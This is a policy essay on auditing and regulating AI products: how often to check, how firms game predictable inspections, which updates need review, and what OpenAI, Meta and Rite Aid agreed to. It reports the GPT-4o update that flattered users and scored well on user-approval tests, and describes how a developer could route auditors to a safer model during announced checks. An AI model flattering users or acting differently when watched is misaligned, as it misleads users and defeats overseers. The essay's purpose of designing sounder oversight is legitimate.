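The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists reports only for periods up to August 2024, and it is unclear how the oversight ended or whether Meta kept the system. Meta's duty to run the system and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations both lasted only as long as the settlement. The end of that promise gave Meta some reason to leave the system on.

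This arrangement is attractive for a regulator of AI because the metric doesn't depend on any particular version of the model. Meta could retrain the algorithms that predict users' interests, or replace the controller, and the next report would still show whether ads reached the intended mix of people. Nobody had to decide whether a change was important enough to invalidate the last report. The parties did need to settle the method of measurement, including the sample size and the cutoff for race. A regulator should also run its own tests on the live product, since the sampling fault went unnoticed while Guidehouse was testing a different configuration.

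The harm in the Justice Department's case was unusually easy to measure. Each time an ad is shown, there is a record of it, and the parties could agree that the eligible audience was the right comparison. There is no such baseline for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and someone has to judge what each conversation meant. The developer would probably use a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

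Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches all of these but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 1,100, of which only 100 would be harmful. If the developer then halved the false alarms, the reported rate of harm would fall by 45 percent, although just as many users would have received harmful replies.

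## Deciding how often to check

Meta had to report on its housing ads every four months, while the FTC's privacy orders require an outside assessment every two years. A short formula shows how much the time a fault goes unnoticed depends on the interval between reviews, and how much it depends on the quality of each review.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose reviews take place every T weeks. A fault, such as a broken safety filter, begins at a random moment and lasts until a reviewer finds it. On average it begins halfway between two reviews, so the first chance to find it comes after T/2 weeks. Let p be the probability that a review finds a fault that exists, and suppose that one review's success doesn't depend on another's. Finding the fault then takes 1/p reviews on average. All but the last of these miss it, and each miss costs another T weeks:

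> average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Time between reviews | Average delay if p = 0.9 | Average delay if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (104 weeks) | 64 weeks | 156 weeks |
| One year (52 weeks) | 32 weeks | 78 weeks |
| One quarter (13 weeks) | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |

With reviews every two years, even a very good reviewer takes more than a year on average to find a fault, and a mediocre one takes three years. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 shortens the delay by 59 percent, slightly more than the reduction from doubling the number of reviews. The table also leaves out the time taken to write the report. Twitter's assessor has sixty days, and adding that time (almost nine weeks) would hardly matter for a two-year cycle but would more than double the delay for a good quarterly review.

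Halving the interval between reviews always halves the average delay in finding a fault, but this helps little if each review has almost no chance of finding it. If that chance is 1 percent, quarterly reviews take 25 years on average to find the fault, longer than an FTC order normally lasts. Two years of quarterly reviews have less than an 8 percent chance of finding it.

The assumption that reviews succeed or fail independently is also optimistic. Suppose each review finds half of all faults. If the misses are random, four reviews will overlook only one fault in sixteen. But if reviewers always find faults in the login system and never look at what outside developers do with users' data, the fourth review will miss the same half as the first. Repeating the same assessment of Facebook every quarter would have produced eight times as many reports, but they would probably still have missed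 its lenient treatment of valuable developers.

An automated test of a chatbot can have the same weakness. If it contains no prompts in Spanish, running it every hour won't reveal a filter that fails in Spanish. New prompts of the same kind correct for chance in which prompts were sampled, but only a different kind of test or a different tester will find what the original design left out.

A regulator can estimate p by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 out of 20, p is roughly 0.6 for faults of that kind. But people can only plant kinds of fault they have thought of, so the estimate will usually be too high for other kinds.

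### Two years of AI releases

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, dates the first of the four to September 30, so the other three followed within 49 days, or about one every sixteen days. At that rate, about 45 models would come out between two biennial assessments.

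Seven weeks is a short period to extrapolate from, and three of the four models came out within nine days of each other. Google released its smaller, faster models less often earlier in the year. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) implies between 21 and 27 releases in two years, depending on the same choice of how to count releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical gap between major releases at about 110 days, which would give only seven in two years. All of these figures count named models and leave out changes to system instructions, filters and routing, which a developer can make without announcing them.

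At 45 releases in two years, a good biennial reviewer would take 27 releases to find an average fault, and a good quarterly reviewer would take three or four. But the formula assumes that a fault lasts until someone finds it, which is often untrue at this speed. A fault might arrive with one release and disappear with the next, sixteen days later. A reviewer who checks every two years has about a 2 percent chance of checking during those sixteen days, and one who checks every quarter has an 18 percent chance. In most cases, a reviewer could learn that users were exposed to the fault only from records or a saved copy of the old version.

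### What happens when the date is predictable

The formula assumes that faults happen by accident, but a company that knows when the reviewer is coming can also arrange to do better that day. The best evidence of this comes from air pollution.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from local monitors to decide whether counties meet its limits for particulates. Daily readings are expensive, so the EPA lets many sites take one every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was much larger in the counties with most to lose. It was more than 7 percent when a county's particulate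 level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had been clean.

Very little else runs on a six-day cycle, so other explanations are unlikely, and Zou tested several. The gap did not appear around sites that took readings every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other pollutants. Most of those monitors followed the six-day calendar, but their readings could not put a county in violation. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. So the areas had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

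The study is less clear about who was responsible. The satellite passed once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured all the air above a square ten kilometers wide, so its data could not identify individual factories. Local governments probably played some part. They were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. But this difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

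Sites that took readings every third day had a gap of less than 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant, although Zou did detect gaming at those sites that were far from a daily monitor. More frequent checks therefore seem to leave fewer unwatched days to exploit, as well as shortening the delay. The extra checks were fairly cheap in this case. The EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily readings, so collecting six times the data cost about twice as much.

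A monitor's operator can also switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer usually keeps the logs that a regulator would rely on, so a settlement should make a gap in them a reason for a check.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

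The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months, and each inspection lasts a week, according to AcademyHealth. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

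In inspection weeks, 7.03 percent of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. At major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points. The margin of error puts the overall gap between 0.01 and 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the drop was larger for the real dates than for 99.5 percent of the shuffled ones.

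It is unclear what the hospitals did differently. Rates of infection and other safety problems that inspectors look for did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested staff were simply more alert. Because the inspections were unannounced, the study shows what happens while an inspector is in the building, but it doesn't show that hospitals prepared for a date they could predict.

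*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) uses daily payroll records to show that nursing homes add staff during an inspection. On the peak day, nurses worked about ten more hours in total than usual, while admissions fell by 9 percent. Temporary discharges rose by 4 percent, mostly because homes sent patients to a hospital and took them back later. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left. The data on when inspections started were unreliable, so the study can't establish how much the homes did before inspectors arrived.

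Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, examined care in nursing homes between inspections. The inspections are supposed to be a surprise, but they must happen at least every 15 months, and three-quarters take place 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. A home is therefore very unlikely to be inspected again for about 35 weeks after an inspection. During those months, staffing and other measures of care were lower, and patients were more likely to die. Care and survival both improved as the next inspection approached.

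The researchers then built a model of how homes respond to the risk of inspection. In this model, the present system saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing of inspections unpredictable, without adding any, would save 10 percent more lives, the same benefit as doing 10 percent more inspections. But regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. These figures are simulated because no regulator has tried the change, though the cycle of effort is directly visible in the daily records behind the model.

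Surprise reviews take longer to find accidental faults than evenly spaced ones. If a review is equally likely to happen at any moment, the average wait for the next one is T, compared with T/2 for evenly spaced reviews, because some gaps are very long and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. This raises the average delay in the formula from T(1/p − 1/2) to T/p. For four reviews a year with p = 0.9, the delay rises from 8 weeks to 14. Random timing is better at discouraging deliberate faults, however, which is a good reason to use some random and some evenly spaced reviews.

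An AI developer could prepare for a predictable check much faster than a nursing home can hire nurses. It could tighten its filters for a week, or send the auditor's account to its safest model, without changing anything for other users. Testing through ordinary customer accounts at times the developer doesn't know in advance makes this much harder.

### The case for periodic audits

The main advantage of scheduled audits over constant checking is depth. A team with two months and full access can interview staff, trace how a decision was made and test parts of the system that no automated check covers. If a regulator split the same budget among eight quarterly reviews, each would be shallower. By the formula, the quarterly reviews would still find faults sooner than one excellent biennial review, as long as each had at least a 19 percent chance of success. But all eight would miss faults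 that only a deep investigation can find.

Scheduled audits also make comparison easier. An auditor can apply the same criteria to every version of a product, or to several companies, whereas each demand letter asks about something different. The nursing home ratings suggest that such comparisons are useful even when companies behave better than usual for an audit. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one. They estimated that staying in a highly rated home reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average risk. The inspectors probably saw every home at its best, but the better homes still tended to score higher. However, the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in how homes affected mortality. They would also mislead about compliance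 with a minimum standard, because a home could meet the standard during the inspection and fall below it the next day.

Some evidence links periodic review to better results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no benefit, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. But several of the favorable studies compared hospitals with good and poor compliance, and a well-run hospital might have both better compliance and fewer deaths without one causing the other.

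The usual objections to more frequent checks are cost and disruption. Gomez and colleagues consider these objections for internal audits, in which a company's own auditors, sometimes with outside help, report to its board. Companies across industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one takes weeks of preparation, fieldwork and writing, much of it by the people under review. At an AI company, those people would often be the safety staff. Too many audits cause what Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue" and leave less time to fix the problems the last one found.

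Continuous auditing, in which software collects and analyzes evidence all the time, has different drawbacks. The company has to build the monitoring system and keep engineers working on it, and internal auditors often lack the skills to use it. The system also gathers large amounts of sensitive data, which someone could steal. Because the auditing software can itself be wrong, someone has to audit it too, a problem that Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress". Once the system is running, though, it spares staff many of the repeated requests for logs and reports that make ordinary audits disruptive.

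These arguments draw on auditing practice in other industries, not on measurements at AI companies, but they still show that the burden of "continuous" checking depends on the type of check. Running an automated test for the hundredth time takes little more than computing power, while a hundredth set of interviews takes about as long as the first. A regulator that requires frequent interviews because automated tests are easy to repeat will exhaust everyone involved. The risk from stolen data also grows if the evidence leaves the company, as it would when a regulator collects it.

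Finally, an audit ends with a conclusion that the auditor has to sign, and the company learns what it must fix. A regulator with a standing right to ask questions can keep asking for years without saying whether the company is complying. This is partly why X Corp. could portray the FTC's letters as harassment.

### A rule for combining the checks

The drafter can start with the harm. Suppose a typical fault in a chatbot would cause 200 harmful replies a week, and the parties will accept 1,000, on average, before someone finds it. The acceptable delay is then five weeks. Rearranging the formula gives the longest interval that meets it:

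> T = acceptable delay ÷ (1/p − 1/2)

A test with p = 0.9 would have to run about every eight weeks, and one with p = 0.5 about every three and a third weeks. If the harm is so severe that no delay is acceptable, the formula gives an interval of zero. A scheduled check can't meet that standard, so the developer has to test each change before it reaches users.

Testing before release also makes sense for lesser harms if the system changes more often than the calculated interval. Software faults tend to begin with a change, so checking then avoids waiting for the next scheduled date. The settlement has to define which changes are material enough to need more than an automated test. Other events should also trigger a check, such as a serious complaint, a newly discovered way around the safety filters, or a gap in the logs. For these events, Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review that takes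 six to eight weeks and offers only limited assurance. At the rate Google released models in the fall of 2026, about three could come out during such a review, so the reviewer should save the version in question on the first day.

Event-triggered checks depend on someone noticing the event and reporting it, and often only the developer can. Unannounced checks don't depend on such reports. The chance of a check should be the same every week, however recent the last one was, so that the developer can never count on a period without one. A one-in-thirteen chance each week gives four checks a year on average. The regulator should draw the dates itself and tell nobody at the company, because even a secret calendar can leak within months.

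| | System changes a few times a year or less | System changes every few weeks or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is limited and reversible | A full audit every one or two years; further checks after complaints | An automated test of every change; a full audit every year |
| Harm is severe or irreversible | A full audit every year; a test before each change; one or two unannounced checks a year | A test before each change; automated tests at random times each week; about four unannounced expert checks a year; a full audit every year |

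The chatbot that might encourage self-harm belongs in the bottom right. Its draft settlement already requires a test before each release and another every week, which gives an average delay of a week and a half even if the test catches only half of all faults. The regulator would add the unannounced checks, using customer accounts, and a yearly audit by clinicians and engineers who look for faults the weekly test can't find. When the auditors find a fault, the parties should add it to the weekly test, because otherwise p for that fault will stay at zero for the other 51 weeks of the year.

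The results can also show whether the regulator should check more often. Suppose the chatbot fails on 2 percent of prompts in an announced test and 3 percent in an unannounced one. With 10,000 prompts in each, chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. If both tests used the same version and the same kinds of prompts, the developer is probably treating the announced test differently. The regulator should rely on the higher figure, move more of its budget to unannounced checks, and send a demand letter asking which filters and models handled each test.

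## Deciding which AI updates need a new check

A settlement needs a rule for deciding which updates are material. A developer that makes twenty changes a week can't put each one through a week-long expert review, because it would need twenty review teams. But reviewing only products with a new name would miss many important changes.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year without changing the model's name.

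The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In one of them, OpenAI added a new score to reinforcement learning, in which the training process scores a model's replies and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The new score was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

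Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as math and coding. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide. Experts chatted with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its release tests measured flattery. The company decided to trust the users' response and release the update.

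The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the reversal followed public complaints. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

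A rule that covered only new model names would have missed this update. A rule that relied on the developer's forecast would probably have missed it too, because OpenAI expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI did check the update, so requiring a review would have changed nothing unless it included a test for flattery. The company promised to add that test and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results look good.

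### Reviewing everything, or only substantial changes

A review rule covers every change, so nobody has to predict which ones will matter. Facebook's product-review clause is one example, and OpenAI's promise to approve the model's behavior at every launch is a voluntary version. The weakness is that the number of changes forces the company to keep most reviews short, and short reviews tend to repeat existing tests.

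A threshold rule requires a new check only when a change is important enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, has long used one. For most devices that need its clearance, the manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates this test and applies it to devices that use AI. The manufacturer must still record changes below the threshold in its own files, so the FDA can inspect the reasoning later.

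The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a similar threshold for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before release, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

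General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. The EU's code of practice for their developers, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to update their safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Further training, new tools and serious incidents can all do this. If the cause is the developer's own change, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing that change. The code also generally requires a new report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. It deals with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it would not cover a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy.

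The difficulty with all of these thresholds is that the developer has to judge how much a change matters before doing the check that would reveal it. A team at OpenAI acting in good faith would probably have put the GPT-4o update below the threshold.

The drafter could instead list the changes that always count, such as any retraining or any new tool. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain that specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles and give companies more certainty, but go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. For frontier developers, they recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding more rules over time. A settlement could do this by defining a material update in general terms and attaching a list of changes that always qualify. The parties could revise the list every year without renegotiating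 the order.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan avoids some of this guesswork. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it first seeks authorization for a device, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in 2022, and they remain optional, as agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The agency published its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

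- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether a person or the software itself will make them, and how often.
- The modification protocol sets out the methods for each change, including the data for retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and the way users will hear about it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all.

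According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), if the plan lists a change and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, the manufacturer only has to document the change. Otherwise it applies the ordinary threshold, which will usually mean a new submission. The FDA's webinar slides give the example of a device that highlights possible cancers in images. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the device, finds that it processes images 20 percent faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release it without asking the FDA. Using the device with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention the dose.

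The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific, testable changes, all within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. If a retrained version misses its target and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. The target in the plan therefore has more force than an internal goal like OpenAI's.

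The requirement to consider changes together would have been useful at OpenAI, where the trouble apparently came from a combination of changes. But a developer can assess a combination on paper without testing it. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, counting the original version, and testing each change alone covers only five of them. The developer doesn't need to test all 32 combinations, but it does need to test the one it is about to release.

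Few manufacturers use these plans. Researchers found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers to using the plans have not been identified. Some manufacturers may not expect to make a change large enough to need a plan.

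The FDA has even less experience with anything like a chatbot. By mid-2026 it did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August the agency published a paper asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency was considering several ways to handle updates, from having manufacturers record changes in their own files to requiring FDA approval before each change. Comments closed on October 19, and the FDA's paper is explicitly not guidance.

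Any settlement that borrows the idea of a plan would face two testing problems raised in that discussion. The FDA usually expects tests on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range may be too large for that to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A chatbot can therefore meet every target in its plan and still fail on a subject that nobody tested. The FDA is also considering testing the product as users will receive it, rather than the underlying model alone. This would at least catch faults caused by instructions or filters.

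A product's performance can also get worse without an update. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's rules require new testing after a design change, while generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do so.

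### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is an example of an order written for an AI system. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, some of which matched customers to people enrolled after incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

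According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask its two suppliers whether they had. It also did not track false matches afterwards. When a newer version let employees report a bad match, the company told them to do so but didn't make sure they did.

The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must also have a program of safeguards for other systems that use biometric information, such as voices, to track customers or flag them as security risks. The program must include testing before use and repeated testing afterwards. If Rite Aid can't control a system's risks, it must stop using that system. It must also investigate customers' complaints and answer them in writing, and those complaints give it evidence independent of its own tests.

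Rite Aid's duty to stop has no equivalent in Facebook's privacy order, which lets the company launch a product however badly it did in its review. But Rite Aid is the first to judge whether it has "controlled" a risk. The outside assessments that the FTC describes cover information security, not the accuracy of matches. Adding a maximum rate of false matches, and a deadline for switching off any system that exceeds it, would make the duty much easier to enforce.

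Rite Aid's experience also shows why a rule about updates should cover data as well as software. The company collected tens of thousands of photos for its database, many of them poor images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. If the software makes one false match in every million comparisons, a store that compares 1,000 visitors a day with 10,000 photos makes ten million comparisons and should expect ten false matches a day. Adding 20,000 photos would raise that to thirty, but a rule that covered only new software versions would not require a check.

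Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired. The order is therefore more useful as a template than as evidence that its testing duties work.

### A safety case that reopens

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, each backed by evidence, so a reader can see what the conclusion depends on. If the parties also attach a measurable warning sign to each claim, an update can trigger a review of only the part of the argument it affects, and the company doesn't have to start again.

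Suppose a retailer has settled charges that its customer-service chatbot misled people about refunds. The company wants to show that the chatbot is safe enough to answer questions about orders and refunds without an employee checking every reply. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates refund rights in no more than 2 percent of conversations | Graded test of 5,000 conversations | A result above 2 percent, or a new refund policy |
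| It rarely agrees with a customer's false statement about an order | Graded test of 1,000 conversations | A result above 6 percent |
| It does not reveal one customer's details to another | Access limits and attempts to break them | A new tool or data source, or one confirmed leak |
| Employees correct serious mistakes within two days | Complaint records | A growing backlog, or a large cut in staff |

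The last row covers a risk that no test of the model can detect. Twitter's layoffs left many of its safeguards with no one responsible for them. When that happens, a safety case should be reopened, even if the software hasn't changed.

The 6 percent limit allows for random variation between tests. If the chatbot normally agrees with false statements 4 percent of the time, a 1,000-conversation test would exceed the limit only about once in a thousand runs.

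This approach might have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. If the company had written a claim for each promise in that document and listed the evidence for each claim, it would have had no evidence to list for the one about flattery. A release rule could then have required OpenAI to supply that evidence before release.

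The developer usually writes the argument and chooses the warning signs, which is a drawback because people arguing that their own product is safe can overlook awkward claims. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan based on aircraft certification for approving frontier AI models, would give the regulator more control. The regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to meet each one. After approval, the developer would receive conditions for using the model and instructions for keeping it safe. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it is hard to write a complete list of requirements and to find reliable experiments for them. Warning signs can't solve either problem, since nobody can set a limit for a harm that is missing from the list.

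### Five updates to a customer-service model

The three kinds of rule, and the safety case, can give quite different answers about the same update. Suppose the retailer's settlement includes a pre-approved plan that allows retraining every three months on recent conversations, as long as both test results stay within the limits in the safety case. The company then makes four changes, and the supplier of its underlying model makes a fifth:

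1. An employee corrects a spelling mistake in the system instructions.
2. An employee adds a sentence telling the chatbot to be warm and avoid contradicting customers.
3. The company retrains the chatbot on recent conversations. It misstates refund rights in 1.6 percent of test conversations and agrees with false statements in 5 percent.
4. The company lets the chatbot issue refunds of up to $100 itself.
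5. The supplier replaces the underlying model without changing its name or telling the retailer.

Under the review rule, the company must write a short review of each change it makes. The threshold rule adapts the FDA's wording to a chatbot. The table shows what each approach requires.

| Update | Review rule | Threshold rule | Pre-approved plan | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spelling | Short review | Record only | Record only | Nothing |
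| 2. Warmer tone | Short review | Probably record only | Probably record only | Reopens if the test exceeds 6 percent |
| 3. Retraining | Short review | Probably a full check | Required tests and a record | Nothing, as results are within limits |
| 4. Refund tool | Short review | Full check | Full check | Reopens the claim about customers' details |
| 5. Supplier's new model | Nothing until the retailer notices | Probably a full check, once it notices | Probably a full check, once it notices | Reopens if a test exceeds its limit |

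The spelling correction is easy, although even here the review rule creates paperwork that the others avoid.

The warmer tone is the most worrying case because it resembles the GPT-4o update. Adding one sentence to the instructions looks too small to count as significant. The plan doesn't list this change, so the company falls back on the significance threshold and probably decides that no new check is needed. The review rule at least makes someone consider the change, but that person may see nothing wrong with politeness. A test is more likely to catch the problem. If the new sentence raised the rate of agreeing with false statements from 4 to 9 percent, the rate measured in a test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly exceed the 6 percent limit. But the company must run the test after every change to the instructions, including those it considers trivial.

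A stricter plan could require approval for every change it doesn't list. The company would then need approval for the warmer tone, but also for the spelling correction. A simpler plan would let the company make unlisted changes to the instructions if the chatbot passes both tests.

The rules also disagree about retraining. It could affect almost any reply, so the company would probably need a full check under the FDA's threshold. The plan allows it because the regulator has already approved the method and the limits. Even if the chatbot counted as high-risk in the EU, planned retraining of this kind would probably not be a substantial modification under the EU's definition. The plan is better for both sides in this case, because the company can release the new version immediately and the regulator knows which results to request.

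Adding the refund tool rightly triggers a full check under both the threshold and the plan, because the chatbot can now pay out money by mistake. But under the safety case in the table, the company reopens only the claim about customers' details. The safety case contains no claim about wrongful payments, because the chatbot couldn't make payments when the company wrote it. When what the chatbot can do changes, the company should therefore look for missing claims as well as recheck the old ones.

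None of the rules handles the supplier's new model well, because the retailer has changed nothing and so has no reason to start a review or consult its plan. Yet Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a third-party model can influence what a product refuses to answer, its content policies and how it formats its replies. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. It has also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications.

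Before the FDA answers, the retailer can require its supplier by contract to keep the current version available and give thirty days' notice before replacing it, which leaves time to test the new one. It can also run the two graded tests every week, as the draft self-harm settlement requires. The settlement should require both the contract terms and the weekly tests, because a supplier may not give notice of an update it considers minor.

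## Obtaining oversight rights before a violation

A regulator can't get a settlement until it has accused a company of something, so most AI developers aren't bound by one. The accusation also limits what the settlement can cover. Twitter misused phone numbers, and its settlement lets the FTC ask about privacy and security for twenty years. The Justice Department got figures on who saw Meta's housing ads because Meta's ad system allegedly discriminated. Neither settlement would let the agency ask whether the company's AI models could help someone build a weapon.

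Settlements also come late. The deception that the government alleged at Facebook began in 2012, and the stronger order took effect in 2020. An eight-year delay is bad when the harm is lost privacy. It would be worse if an AI developer's first serious violation were a disaster, because an order imposed afterward would come too late to prevent most of the harm.

Authorities can get oversight rights before a violation by making them a condition of an approval the company needs, or by passing a law that covers every company of a certain kind. California and Delaware used the first method with OpenAI in October 2025.

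### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's also represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everyone. So when OpenAI planned to turn its business into a for-profit company outside the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object without alleging any violation.

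They used that position to change the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, for which the state hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Delaware then issued a statement of no objection, and California signed an agreement containing nearly the same commitments, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four of its provisions matter most for oversight:

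| Provision | What OpenAI agreed to | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safety measures, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | Advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority |
| Meetings | Senior company executives are available every quarter, and more often as needed; nonprofit directors are available twice a year | A say in the agenda, and "timely information" about operations and progress toward the mission |
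| Notice of corporate changes | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker shareholder rights for itself, or a headquarters outside California | All material facts about the change, answers to further questions, and outside experts at the nonprofit's expense |
| Public report | The company reports at least once a year on its progress toward the mission | The same report as everyone else |

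In some ways these terms are stronger than those in the FTC's privacy orders. The California agreement has no end date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a product launch, a power Facebook's privacy committee lacks. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI's own directors, not the states, have the power to halt a release. When the parties signed their agreement, every member of the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The attorney general receives the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, but the public has not seen it.

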